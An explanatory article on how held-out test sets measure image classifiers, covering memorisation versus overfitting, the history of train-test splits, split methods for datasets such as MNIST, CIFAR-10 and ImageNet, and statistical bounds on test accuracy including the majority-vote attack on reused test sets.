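# Held-out test sets and memorisation in neural image classifiers: what held-out accuracy does and does not show

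## Why classifiers are tested on images they were not trained on

An image classifier is a program that assigns each image one label from a fixed list. For example, it might label photographs as "frog", "truck" or "ship", or scanned digits as 0 to 9. Most modern image classifiers are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. The network has to learn how to tell a frog from a truck using labelled examples rather than written rules, and it can come to give the right answers on those examples without having learned any rule.

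For this reason, developers withhold some of the labelled images and count how many of them the finished classifier gets right. The withheld images are called the test set, or held-out set, and the images the classifier learns from are called the training set. A typical example is CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 colour images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes. According to a TU Delft course handout, 50,000 of the images are for training and 10,000 for testing.

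### How training works

The network receives an image as a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel. It multiplies these numbers by weights, adds up the results and passes the sums through further, similar layers until the last layer produces a score for every label. The label with the highest score is the network's prediction.

Training starts from random weights, so the network's first answers are no better than guesses. For each batch of training images, the training program computes a loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct labels low scores. Backpropagation then goes back through the layers and calculates how a small change in each weight would change the loss. The program moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. After many passes through the training set, most of the network's answers match the labels.

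This procedure directly improves only the network's agreement with the training labels. Weights that respond to the outline of a hull lower the loss on pictures of ships, but so do weights that respond to a stray bright pixel unique to one of those pictures. Large networks can fit even labels that experimenters assigned at random, as a later section describes. A network can therefore score perfectly on the training images whether or not it has learned what ships look like.

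The problem is older than neural networks. Lei (2025), in *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability*, attributes it to noise, the accidental features of a particular sample. When a model is tested on its training data, the same noise affects both how the model is fitted and how well it appears to fit, so the error is typically lower than it would be on future data. The statistician Bradley Efron called this difference "optimism" in 1986.

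### The lookup table

The extreme case of memorisation is a program with no neural network that stores all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images with their labels. Given an image, it searches for an exact pixel-by-pixel match. It returns the stored label if it finds one, and otherwise picks one of the ten labels at random.

This program classifies every training image correctly, assuming that no image occurs twice with different labels. It almost never finds a match for a new image, because its 50,000 stored examples are a tiny fraction of the possible images. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so the number of possible images has more than 7,000 digits. Without a match, the program guesses among the ten classes and is right about one time in ten. On 10,000 new images it would get about 1,000 correct, with a standard deviation of 30, so its accuracy would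 almost always be between 9% and 11%.

The online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* uses the same example, and adds that a lookup table could perform well if there were so few possible inputs that training could cover most of them. The University of Cambridge handout *Dataset splitting* says that anyone who expected only inputs already in the training data could use a lookup instead of learning. Image classifiers are worth building because the images they are used on are new.

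Training accuracy is the share of training images that a classifier labels correctly, which is 100% for the lookup table. Held-out accuracy is the same share for the test images, about 10% here. The generalisation gap is training accuracy minus held-out accuracy, about 90 percentage points here. A classifier generalises if it succeeds on new images from the same source as its training images, which the lookup table does not do.

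### Memorising and overfitting

A classifier can memorise much of its training set and still learn patterns that also apply to new images. The lookup table fails on new images because it has only memorised examples to use, so its failure does not show that memorising itself makes a classifier bad at new images.

Label memorisation here means that a classifier gets a training image right but would have got it wrong if that image had been left out of the training set. (A later section describes experiments that turn this into a score for each image.) Overfitting to the training set, by contrast, means fitting the training images in ways that make the classifier worse on new ones. *Generalization*, a set of Boston University course notes, demonstrates overfitting by fitting polynomials of increasing degree to points generated from a sine curve. The error on those points falls with each added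 degree until it reaches zero, but the error on newly generated points is lowest for the cubic and rises at higher degrees.

Suppose the training set contains one picture of a frog labelled "truck". To give that label, a network must memorise it, since nothing about frogs would lead to that answer. If the network stores the exception so narrowly that only a near-copy of the picture would trigger it, its answers to all other images stay the same, and it has memorised without overfitting. If it instead becomes more likely to call green, blurry things trucks, it has both memorised and overfitted.

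A classifier can store its whole training set and still do much better than guessing on new images. A nearest-neighbour classifier stores every training image, as the lookup table does, but gives a new image the label of the most similar stored one. Its training accuracy is 100% because every training image is its own nearest neighbour. In the 1960s, a team at the Stanford Research Institute tried this method on handwritten letters and digits, 36 classes in all. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), the error rate was 47.5%. Guessing would be wrong about 97% of the time. Presumably the classifier would also have misread about half of its training characters if it had classified each one without its stored copy, and those are the characters it had memorised in the strict sense.

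Developers of image classifiers often choose among networks that all fit the training set perfectly, as Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Deep Learning* points out. The larger of these networks often do better on new images, although the polynomial example suggests they should do worse. A training accuracy of 100% therefore proves neither overfitting nor learning, and developers can only tell which has occurred by testing the network on new images.

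A second kind of overfitting, overfitting to the test set, happens when a developer chooses models by their test score until the score exceeds their accuracy on fresh images from the same source. Suppose that a developer trains a hundred networks, tests all of them on the same 10,000 images and keeps the best. Part of that network's lead will be luck with those particular images. Fairness and Machine Learning's *Datasets* also calls this adaptive or human-in-the-loop overfitting. It can happen even if no network trains on a test image, because the developer uses the test results to choose between networks. The common advice is therefore to make such choices on a separate validation set. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical and applied researchers, reserves the test set for a procedure that the developer has already selected and frozen.

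### What a high held-out score rules out

A classifier that had only memorised its training images would label those images correctly, but it would have no stored label for a new image and could only guess. On new images drawn independently from the same source, with ten equally common classes, it would be right about 10% of the time. If a classifier scores 90% on such images, it must have learned something that holds beyond the training images.

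This argument holds however the classifier works, whether it is a punched-card program from 1960 or a network with a billion weights that nobody can interpret. This generality largely explains why the method has lasted.

High held-out accuracy shows only that the classifier has done more than memorise its training images. A network with 100% training accuracy and 90% held-out accuracy may well have memorised a tenth of its training labels, and the held-out score does not show which ones. The score also does not show what else the network learned. It could have learned the shape of the object, or a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label within one source of images but not elsewhere.

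The argument also fails if the test images are not new. If 2,000 of the 10,000 test images were exact copies of training images, the lookup table would get all of those right, plus a tenth of the other 8,000, and score 28% without having learned anything. Such copies occur in well-known image collections, and later sections give the counts.

A low held-out score does not prove memorisation, because an untrained network also scores low. Training accuracy distinguishes the two cases. The lookup table scores 100% on the training images and 10% on the held-out images, while the untrained network scores about 10% on both.

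Accuracy counts as high only in comparison with guessing. *Model validation in machine learning* gives the example of a medical test set of 18 cases, only one of them positive, on which a model gets 17 right, an accuracy of 94.4%. A program that answered "negative" every time would get the same score.

### From punched cards to shared benchmarks

Statisticians were withholding data for testing before computers were used for classification. Lei traces the practice to a 1931 study by Larson, who split the sample because people usually apply a regression equation to data other than the data they derived it from. Stone (1974) and Geisser (1975) developed the general form of cross-validation, in which each part of a sample serves in turn as test data.

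The history of testing pattern recognition methods on new images begins at Bell Labs in 1959. Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky built a scanner and collected the 26 capital letters and ten digits from each of 50 writers, for a total of 1,800 characters. They stored each character on punched cards as a 12-by-12 grid of black or white cells, then used the cards to test other people's methods. Woody Bledsoe and his colleague Browning had reported 78.4% accuracy for their method, but it got 19.6% on the new characters (Orr and Kang, 2024, *AI as a Sport*).

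Memorisation may not explain the whole drop. The two figures come from different sets of characters, so differences in the handwriting or scanning could account for some of it. Bledsoe was surprised and asked for the cards. He trained on 40 of the writers and tested on the remaining ten, which Orr and Kang consider the first documented split of this kind in the field. His error rate was still about 60%. He attributed this to too little data and thought that good performance might take a thousand alphabets. Chao Kong Chow of the Burroughs Corporation used the same split and reduced the error rate to 41.7%, so the two laboratories' scores could be fairly compared.

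Highleyman also produced the first formal study, *The Design and Analysis of Pattern Recognition Experiments* (Highleyman, 1962). He separated the design of a recognition machine from its testing, with different sample patterns for each, and examined how well the test result estimates the true error rate. One of his results was that the test portion should never be smaller than the design portion. His own doctoral project followed that rule. In *Dr. Bill's Doctoral Thesis* (Highleyman, 2017), he recalls that he fitted his classifier to half of a set of handwritten digits from fifty people and tested it on the other half. He recalls that it read 73% of them correctly and that Bell Labs ended the project because of that result. Present-day collections do not follow the rule (CIFAR-10 keeps one image in six for testing). A score from 10,000 test images is fairly precise whatever share of the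 collection they make up, unlike a score from a few hundred punched cards.

Richard Duda and Peter Hart, who had worked on Highleyman's characters, wrote in their 1973 textbook that early researchers had often designed and tested a classifier on the same data. They also warned of a subtler mistake, a long series of refinements guided by repeated tests on one set, which they called "training on the testing data".

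Sharing the data spread the method. In 1963, Highleyman offered to mail copies of his characters to anyone who would pay for duplication and postage. It is unclear how many copies he sent. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* suggests fewer than twenty, while *Document Systems Analysis* (Nagy, 2010), a participant's history, records over 50 requests by August 1967. Both may be right, since some requests may not have been filled. Nagy also reports that a committee of the IEEE, an engineers' association, took up the idea, advertising six data sets in January 1972 and selling 60 copies by June 1973.

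Testing on held-out data became widespread in machine learning in the late 1980s, helped by a public repository of data sets that David Aha opened at the University of California, Irvine, in 1987. In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a neural network on 7,291 images of handwritten digits and reported its error on both the training set and the test set, as Karpathy notes in *Deep Neural Nets*, a retrospective on their paper.

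MNIST followed in 1998, with 60,000 digits for training and 10,000 for testing. LeCun kept a public list of test results, and in February 1999 the error rates on it ranged from 12.0% for a simple linear classifier to 0.7% for the best neural network. ImageNet is much larger. Its 2012 contest version has 1,000 classes, with about 1.3 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images, according to Johnson's University of Michigan slides (*Lecture 2*, 2019). Researchers usually report accuracy on the 50,000 validation images, using them as a test set.

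With all of these collections, the developer knows which images the classifier was trained on. But according to an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, many recent models train on huge, barely curated collections from the web, so an evaluator doesn't know which images they have already seen. The held-out score of such a model counts as evidence against memorisation only once someone has established that the test images are new to it.

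## How images are divided into training and test sets

A held-out score measures how well a classifier does on one particular set of withheld images, so its meaning depends on how the developer chose them. From the same pool of labelled medical scans, a developer could withhold some scans of patients who also appear in the training set, every scan of certain patients, or the most recent scans. The same network may score quite differently on each of these test sets.

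### Shuffling and cutting

The simplest procedure is a random split. The developer shuffles the list of images, cuts it at a chosen point, trains on one part and tests on the other. The shuffle matters because people rarely store images in random order. If a developer listed the 60,000 images of CIFAR-10 alphabetically by class and cut the list after image 50,000, the test set would consist of 4,000 ships and 6,000 trucks, and the training set would contain no trucks.

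A random shuffle gives every image the same chance of being in the test set. Accuracy on the test set then estimates how often the classifier would be right on new images from the same source. This is what a developer wants to know if the images the classifier will be used on resemble those in the original pool, and if no image in the pool is closely related to another.

Shuffling and splitting a dataset puts each file in only one set, but copies of the same picture may end up in both. *CÆNL* (2026), a paper on choosing which images to label, used a 100-class portion of ImageNet. Its training and validation lists had no file in common, but a comparison of file contents found five matches between them.

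### Stratifying by class

A random split leaves the number of test images in each class to chance. Take a pool of 60,000 images in ten equal classes, from which the developer draws 10,000 for testing. The expected number of frogs is 10,000 × 0.1 = 1,000. The variance is

10,000 × 0.1 × 0.9 × (50,000 / 59,999) ≈ 750,

which gives a standard deviation of about 27. (The last factor is there because the developer draws without putting images back.) About 95% of such draws would contain between 946 and 1,054 frogs. In a stratified split, the developer shuffles each class separately and takes one sixth of it, so the test set has exactly 1,000 frogs.

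With classes this large, stratifying changes the score very little. If a classifier's accuracy on frogs is 20 percentage points lower than on everything else, 27 extra frogs lower its overall accuracy by about 0.05 points. Stratifying matters more for rare classes. If only ten of 1,000 scans show a disease, a random fifth of the scans will include no diseased ones about 11% of the time, and the test then cannot show whether the classifier can detect the disease. A stratified fifth always includes two, which is still very few.

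The score from a stratified split estimates accuracy on new images with the same class proportions, which may differ from the proportions in use. Wagstaff (2025), in *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges*, compared the digits in MNIST's test set with those in a large sample of US postal codes. The most common digits were 1, 2, 7 and 9 in MNIST but 0, 3, 4 and 5 in the postal codes. A developer who knows the proportions in use can correct for the difference by measuring accuracy for each class and weighting the results by those proportions.

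### Setting aside a validation set

Training adjusts a network's weights, but the developer has to choose other settings, called hyperparameters, such as the number of layers or how far each training step moves the weights. Comparing different settings on the test set would lead to the overfitting described in the previous section, so developers usually split the images three ways. With 60,000 images, a developer might train each candidate network on 45,000, compare the candidates on a validation set of 5,000, and test only the best one on the remaining 10,000.

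The validation scores are used to choose which candidate network to keep, but they tend to overstate how good it is, just as test scores would if they were used repeatedly. The test score estimates how good the chosen network is, provided that nobody changes the network after seeing the score.

In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton used a validation set to choose four constants in the layers of the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest. During training, they also divided the step size by ten whenever the validation error stopped improving. The validation images never changed a weight directly, but they influenced the final network through these choices, so its accuracy on them was no longer an independent test.

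### Cross-validation

In a small collection, a single test set may be too small to give a precise score. With k-fold cross-validation, the developer can test on every image without testing any classifier on its own training images. The developer shuffles the images and divides them into k equal parts, called folds, then trains k classifiers from scratch, leaving out a different fold each time and testing on that fold. With 1,000 images and ten folds, each classifier trains on 900 images and is tested on the other 100. The average of the ten scores is based on tests of all 1,000 images.

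This average estimates how well the training procedure works with 900 training images, and is not the accuracy of any single classifier. Developers often then train a final classifier on all 1,000 images, which leaves none to test it on. They assume it will do at least as well as the ten earlier classifiers because it has slightly more images to learn from.

The ten scores are also less informative than scores from ten separate experiments. Any two of the training sets share 800 of their 900 images, so an unusual group of images can affect most of the classifiers at once. Researchers at the University of Waikato avoided this problem with SINS-10, a collection of 100,000 images, by training each model on a separate set of images. This let them compare methods with a standard statistical test, but each model learned from far fewer images.

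Cross-validation with k folds also multiplies the computing time by k. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton needed five to six days to train their network once, so ten folds would have taken about two months. This is probably one reason large image collections come with a single fixed split. A fixed split also lets laboratories compare their scores on the same images.

### Keeping related images together

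Suppose a hospital has scans of 100 patients, with 50 slices (cross-sectional images) from each. A developer shuffles the 5,000 slices and puts 4,000 in the training set and 1,000 in the test set. On average, 40 of a patient's slices go into the training set and ten into the test set. A patient is absent from the training set only if all 50 of their slices are in the test set. The probability of that is below 0.2⁵⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁵, so virtually every patient in the test set is also in the training set.

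Neighbouring slices of one body look much alike and usually have the same diagnosis. A network could therefore memorise patients rather than individual images, by learning to associate each patient's anatomy with a diagnosis. It could score close to 100% on the 1,000 withheld slices and still do no better than guessing on a patient outside the training set. A high held-out score does not rule out pure memorisation here, because the test slices are new images of patients who are already in the training set.

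In a grouped split, the developer shuffles patients instead of slices, for example putting 80 patients in the training set and 20 in the test set. The score then estimates accuracy on slices from a new patient. There are still 1,000 test slices, but they come from only 20 people, and the classifier may get all 50 slices from one person wrong. The score is therefore much less precise than one from 1,000 unrelated images. It will often also be lower than the score from shuffling slices, and a later section reports by how much.

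The right way to group images depends on what will be new when the classifier is in use. For a handwriting reader, the images should usually be grouped by writer, and Bledsoe's division of Highleyman's fifty writers into forty and ten was an early grouped split. If a diagnostic program will go to other hospitals, the developer should withhold whole hospitals, because keeping patients apart is not enough. Sometimes no grouping is necessary. For example, a phone that learns its owner's handwriting will keep reading the same person's writing, so a random split of that person's characters gives a fair test.

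### Cutting by date

A developer can also train on images from before a certain date and test on later ones. The score estimates how well a classifier built on that date would have done on later images. This matters when the subject changes over time, as cars and telephones do. A low score alone does not show whether the classifier learned little or the subject changed. Withholding some of the earlier images from training as well helps to distinguish the two. If the classifier does well on those but badly on the later ones, the subject has probably changed.

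A cutoff date can also help keep old test images out of a new test set. For one track of the *2018 Low-Power Image Recognition Challenge* (2018), a contest for energy-efficient classifiers, the organisers collected new test images from the photo-sharing site Flickr. They accepted only pictures uploaded after June 2017, to avoid repeating test images from earlier years. A date cutoff can miss old pictures that people upload again. The organisers also shrank the images to 30 by 30 pixels and compared them with the earlier ones to remove duplicates.

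### How many images to withhold

Putting more images in the test set leaves fewer for training. Suppose a developer has 1,000 unrelated images and a classifier that is right 90% of the time. Testing it on 50 of them gives a score with a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points, which is too imprecise to distinguish a good classifier from a mediocre one. Testing on 500 reduces this to 1.3 points (the next section explains the calculation), but leaves only half of the collection for training, which will probably make the classifier worse.

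The conflict between keeping images for training and holding them out for testing fades as collections grow, because the precision of measured accuracy depends on the number of test images, not on their share of the collection. Developers with very large collections can hold out many images and still have plenty for training. Krizhevsky and colleagues followed the convention of the time and held out half of a version of ImageNet that had 8.9 million images and no established test set.

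A large test set can still have few images per class. ImageNet's 50,000 validation images include only 50 from each of its 1,000 classes, so misclassifying one more image lowers the accuracy for its class by two percentage points.

### MNIST

MNIST comes from two sets of handwritten digits that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) collected. NIST intended one, written by Census Bureau employees, for training and the other, written by 500 high-school students, for testing. The students' digits were much harder to read. A classifier's score on them therefore depended both on how well it had learned to read digits and on how much the students' handwriting differed from that of the Census employees.

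LeCun, Cortes and Burges explain in *The MNIST Database* that they put the digits of 250 students in the training set and those of another 250 in the test set, then filled each set up to 60,000 with digits from Census employees. They made sure that no writer appeared in both sets. MNIST's split is therefore grouped by writer, and its score estimates accuracy on digits from new writers, about half of them by students and half by Census staff. NIST's collection has an average of 113 digits per writer, according to Wagstaff, so a random split would have put practically every writer in both sets.

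MNIST's makers released only 10,000 of the 60,000 test digits. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, suggest that the full set may have been too slow to process on the computers of the time. They matched the MNIST digits to NIST's records and found that 4,999 of the 10,000 came from 48 Census employees. The other 5,001 came from the 250 test students, so the standard test set represents at most 298 people. Yadav and Bottou think the small number of employees does little harm, since their neat digits account for few of the errors. The training set has 539 writers by Wagstaff's count. The makers' page gives about 250, which seems to leave out the Census employees.

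### CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 takes its images from a collection of 80 million tiny pictures gathered from the web, and its split is random but stratified by class. According to Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, the test set contains exactly 1,000 randomly selected images from each class, which leaves 5,000 per class for training. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, each with 500 training and 100 test images. Stratifying makes more difference there, since a simple random draw would give each class about 100 test images with a standard deviation of 9.

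Neither collection has an official validation set, so developers usually take one from the training images. Some researchers also discard the official split. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, pooled all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images and drew 30 new three-way splits for each network design, so that their conclusions would not depend on a single split.

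### ImageNet

For the contest version of ImageNet, described in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues took the training images from the existing ImageNet database. They collected additional images by the same method and divided these at random into validation and test sets. Since 2012 the training set has had 1,281,167 images, with 732 to 1,300 in each class. Each class also has 50 validation images and 100 test images.

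Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* that the validation images date from up to three years after the training images, and that some classes differ between the two sets. The "canoe" class consists mainly of canoes in the training set but only of kayaks in the validation set. In the "planetarium" class, 34 of the 50 validation images show the same building in Buenos Aires, which also appears many times in the training set. A network that had memorised this building could classify about two thirds of the class correctly. Keeping all images of the same building in one set would have prevented this.

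The labels are also less certain than the dataset's makers believed. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images by hand and found five errors, or 0.3%. But *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) cites a project that relabelled all 50,000 validation images and assigned 2,597 of them, about 5%, to none of the 1,000 classes. The validation and test images come from one random division, so chance cannot explain this gap, and the checkers presumably applied different standards.

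Researchers came to use the validation set as a test set because its labels are public. The organisers released the test images but have kept their labels secret since the 2011 contest, to discourage entrants from tuning on them. Researchers had to upload their predictions to a server, which limited each team to two submissions a week. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton could not get a test score for every network they tried in 2012, so they reported validation errors for the rest. They used validation and test error rates interchangeably because, in their experience, the two differed by no more than 0.1 percentage points.

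When the validation images serve as the test set, a careful developer needs a new validation set. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) describes setting aside 50,000 of the training images for this purpose, which leaves 1,231,167 for training. Because the new validation images come from the older group of images, they are more like the remaining training images than the final test images are, and scores on them may be too optimistic. Many widely used programs skip this step and use the same 50,000 images to choose settings and report results, as discussed in a later section.

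## What probability theory guarantees for held-out accuracy

A classifier that labels 9,500 of 10,000 test images correctly has a held-out accuracy of 95%. Another 10,000 images from the same source would have given a slightly different figure. The developer wants to know the classifier's true accuracy, p, the probability that it labels a new image from the source correctly. Nobody can observe p directly, but under two assumptions, probability theory shows how close the held-out accuracy is likely to be to p.

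One assumption is that the test images are drawn independently from the source distribution, which is the probability distribution of the images that a given process produces. (A later section covers images from other sources.) The other is that the classifier is fixed before it is run on the test images, and that nothing about those images influenced its weights or the developer's decision to test it.

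### Why the size of the network does not matter

Each test image is given a value of 1 if the classifier is right and 0 if it is wrong. The classifier is fixed and the image is a random draw from the source, so the value is 1 with probability p, the classifier's true accuracy, and its expected value is p. The held-out accuracy is the average of n such values, so its expected value is also p. Held-out accuracy is therefore an unbiased estimate of p, meaning that over many test sets it would average out to p.

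This argument does not depend on the number of weights, the training method or how much the network has memorised. *Generalized Resubstitution for Classification Error Estimation* (2021) notes that the result holds for any sample size and any distribution. The result does not hold for training accuracy, because training has adjusted the weights to suit the training images. For example, the lookup table classifies every training image correctly, although its p is only 10%.

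Learning theorists have also tried to bound how far training accuracy can exceed p, which would make a test set unnecessary. These bounds do depend on the size of the model, and many use the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of examples to which a type of model can give every possible two-class labelling. For a linear classifier this is one more than the number of inputs, or 3,073 for CIFAR-10 images. For deep networks, according to Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Classification*, such guarantees would require an absurd number of training examples, perhaps trillions. A few thousand withheld images are enough to measure the same network's accuracy.

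### How precise the score is

Each of the n numbers has variance p(1 − p). Because the images are independent, the variances add up, and the standard deviation of the average, called the standard error, is

√(p(1 − p) / n).

For n = 10,000 and p = 95%, the standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0022, or 0.22 percentage points. With this many images, the score approximately follows a normal distribution, so about 95% of test sets would give a score within 1.96 standard errors (0.43 points) of p. Since p is unknown, the developer uses the observed accuracy in the formula. A score of 95.0% then gives an interval from about 94.6% to 95.4%.

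Halving the standard error takes four times as many images. The standard error is largest for a classifier that is right half the time, and even then 10,000 images give an interval of about ±1 point. Dive into Deep Learning notes that many popular test sets are this size, yet thousands of papers a year present improvements of a point or less as important.

The normal approximation becomes unreliable when a classifier makes only a handful of errors on the whole test set. Hoeffding's inequality, published in 1963, avoids the approximation. For any p and any n, the probability that the score differs from p by at least t is at most

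2 exp(−2nt²).

Setting this to 5% with n = 10,000 gives t = √(ln 40 / 20,000) ≈ 0.0136, or 1.36 points. The interval is about three times as wide as the previous one, mainly because the bound has to hold for every possible p, including 50%. A developer can also solve the formula for n to decide how many images to withhold. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) gives n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2t²) for keeping the error below t with probability 1 − δ. Keeping it below one point at 95% confidence therefore takes 18,445 images. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives about 15,000 because it uses a version that counts errors in only one direction.

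Hoeffding's inequality also limits the probability that a pure memoriser gets a high score. The lookup table's true accuracy is 10%, so a score of 90% would be 80 percentage points too high. On 10,000 independent images, the probability of an error that large is at most exp(−2 × 10,000 × 0.8²) = exp(−12,800), which is less than 1 in 10⁵⁵⁰⁰. On just 50 images it is still below 1 in 10²⁷. A very small test set is therefore enough to detect pure memorisation, and developers need large ones mostly to tell good classifiers apart.

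All of these intervals require the test images to be independent. In the hospital example from the previous section, the grouped split had 1,000 test slices from 20 patients. Suppose a classifier gets every slice right for 90% of patients and every slice wrong for the rest. The test then amounts to 20 independent trials, with a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 20), or 6.7 points. Using n = 1,000 in the formula would give 0.9 points. The score is still unbiased, because dependence between test images does not change the expected value of an average. Shuffling slices instead of patients is worse, because it violates the other assumption, that nothing about the test images has influenced the classifier.

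### Testing many models

A 95% interval misses the true accuracy one time in twenty. If a developer tests 20 classifiers and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one interval misses is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

To cover all the classifiers at once, statisticians use the union bound, which says that the probability of at least one of several events is no greater than the sum of their probabilities. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, combine it with Hoeffding's inequality. If k classifiers are fixed in advance, the probability that any of their scores is off by more than t is at most

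2k exp(−2nt²).

For 1,000 classifiers and 10,000 images, setting this bound to 5% gives t = √(ln 40,000 / 20,000), or 2.3 percentage points. For a million classifiers, t is 3.0 points. Because the error scales as √(log k / n), testing many models increases it only slightly, as long as all of them are fixed before the first score is seen.

This bound also covers a developer who picks the network with the highest score. Suppose all 1,000 networks have a true accuracy of 95% and make their mistakes independently. The best of them will score about 95.7% by luck, well within the 2.3 points. Real networks tend to fail on the same images, so their scores differ less by luck, and *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) uses this to derive a tighter bound.

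Researchers still apply the union bound to new problems. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) uses it for software agents that propose changes to themselves, dividing the permitted chance of error among the candidate changes. Each candidate must be frozen before a fresh sample is collected to test it, and the guarantee does not cover unrestricted reuse of one sample.

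### Comparing two models on the same images

Suppose that network A gets 9,500 of 10,000 test images right and network B gets 9,540. If each had its own test set, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.22² + 0.21²), or about 0.30 percentage points. The difference of 0.40 points would be only 1.3 standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance.

But both networks were tested on the same images, so most of the luck in the test set affects them equally. An unusually blurry set of images lowers both scores. Suppose that both networks get the same 400 images wrong, that B alone gets another 100 right and that A alone gets another 60 right. Only those last 160 images help show which network is better. If the networks were equally good, each of the 160 would be as likely to favour A as B, and a split at least as uneven as 100 to 60 would occur only about 0.2% of the time. Equivalently,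 the standard error of the difference is √160 / 10,000, or 0.13 percentage points, and B's lead is more than three times that.

This image-by-image comparison of two models is called a paired test. Pairing helps most when the models make similar mistakes. If A and B had made mistakes independently, they would have disagreed on about 914 images, and pairing would not have helped.

Blum and Hardt used a paired test on the ten leading entries in a photo-quality contest run by Kaggle, which hosts prediction contests. They compared the top entry with each of the others on data that had played no part in selecting the ten. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, only the entries ranked eighth and ninth differed significantly from the first.

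### When earlier scores guide the next model

Developers rarely settle on 1,000 networks in advance. They test one, look at the score, change something and test again. Writing about his book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt says practitioners did the opposite of what the rule in statistics was, which was to lock test sets in a vault.

The argument for unbiasedness fails once a score influences the next network. If the developer keeps a change because it raised the score on the test images, the new network depends partly on those images, and its probability of classifying one of them correctly may be higher than p. This is adaptive reuse, which Duda and Hart warned about in 1973. It can happen even if the developer never sees the test images or their labels, because the scores alone carry information about the labels.

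### The majority-vote attack

Blum and Hardt describe an attack that shows how much harm this can do. Suppose a test set contains 10,000 images from two equally common classes. The attacker has no training data and never looks at an image, but can submit lists of 10,000 labels and learn each list's accuracy.

The attacker first submits 1,000 lists of random guesses, whose scores cluster around 50% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The attacker then swaps the two labels throughout every list that scored below 50%, so that a score of 49.3%, for example, becomes 50.7%. Every list now scores at least 50%, and the average is about 50.4%. Finally, the attacker gives each image the label that most of the 1,000 lists give it.

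A single list has an advantage of only 0.4 points, but the vote amplifies it. For any one image, the expected number of correct votes is 504 out of 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 16. The correct label wins when the count is no more than about a quarter of a standard deviation below its average. This happens about 60% of the time, so the final list scores about 60% on the test set.

On fresh images it scores 50%. Each list is equally likely to be right or wrong about an image outside the test set, whether or not the attacker has inverted it, and a vote among coin tosses is another coin toss. (In Blum and Hardt's own version, the attacker discards the low-scoring lists instead of inverting them. With the same 1,000 queries that would reach about 57%.)

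For a classifier fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality puts the chance that test accuracy exceeds true accuracy by 10 points below 1 in 10⁸⁶. This bound applies to the 1,000 random lists, whose scores all stay close to 50%. It does not apply to the final list, because the attacker built that list from test scores, and that single step is enough to produce the whole false gain.

### How fast the false gain grows

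With k lists and n test images, luck gives each list an advantage of roughly 1/√n. Adding up the votes multiplies this advantage by k, but the random variation grows only as √k, so the ratio of the two grows as √(k/n), and the false gain grows with it. For two classes the gain is about 0.32 × √(k/n) while it is small, so the attacker needs four times as many queries to double it. The table compares this with picking the best single list, for 10,000 test images.

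| Random lists submitted | Best single list | Majority vote | Majority vote on fresh images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51.3% | 53.2% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 51.6% | 60.0% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 51.9% | 78.8% | 50% |

The union bound can cover adaptive reuse if k counts every classifier the developer might have ended up with. The attacker keeps or inverts each of 1,000 lists, so there are up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible final lists. With k = 2¹⁰⁰⁰, the formula gives a maximum error of 18.7 points, so a ten-point gain is within the bound.

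*Patterns, predictions, and actions* extends this reasoning to any strategy by drawing a tree. Each node is a classifier, with a branch to the next classifier for each of the n + 1 scores it could receive. After k rounds the tree has at most about (n + 1)ᵏ nodes. A fixed strategy determines the whole tree before the developer sees any score, so the union bound applies to it. The resulting bound on the error is of order √(k log(n) / n), only slightly more than the vote achieves. Therefore, no strategy can do much better than the vote in general, and a guarantee that covers every strategy must be far weaker than the one for models fixed in advance.

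Having more classes makes the attack harder. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) showed that an attacker who starts with no knowledge of the labels needs at least about m/2 times as many queries with m classes as with two, up to logarithmic factors, to make the same modest gain. The paper's own fast attack needed more queries than this minimum, but *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (2019) gave efficient attacks that reach it.

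Feldman and colleagues also attacked ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, starting from a network that was about 75% accurate. Their most effective strategy, choosing only among the few labels that the network ranked highest for each image, raised the score by about 3 points in 5,000 queries. With two classes and random guesses, the same ratio of queries to images gives 10 points.

Honest developers wouldn't submit random guesses, but combining the models that scored best on a test set is a milder form of the same procedure. The theory describes the worst case, and ordinary development may overfit the test set far less. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* found little evidence of substantial overfitting in over a hundred Kaggle contests, and a later section examines why.

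### Limiting what the scores reveal

The simplest protection is to limit the number of scores each team can get. At the ImageNet server's limit of two submissions a week, one team would need almost ten years to submit 1,000 lists. Another protection is to use new images for each round. If the attacker got the first 1,000 scores from one half of the test set and the final score from the other half, the final list would score about 50%. But a developer who adjusts a network a hundred times would need a hundred test sets, and dividing 10,000 images among them leaves only 100 in each.

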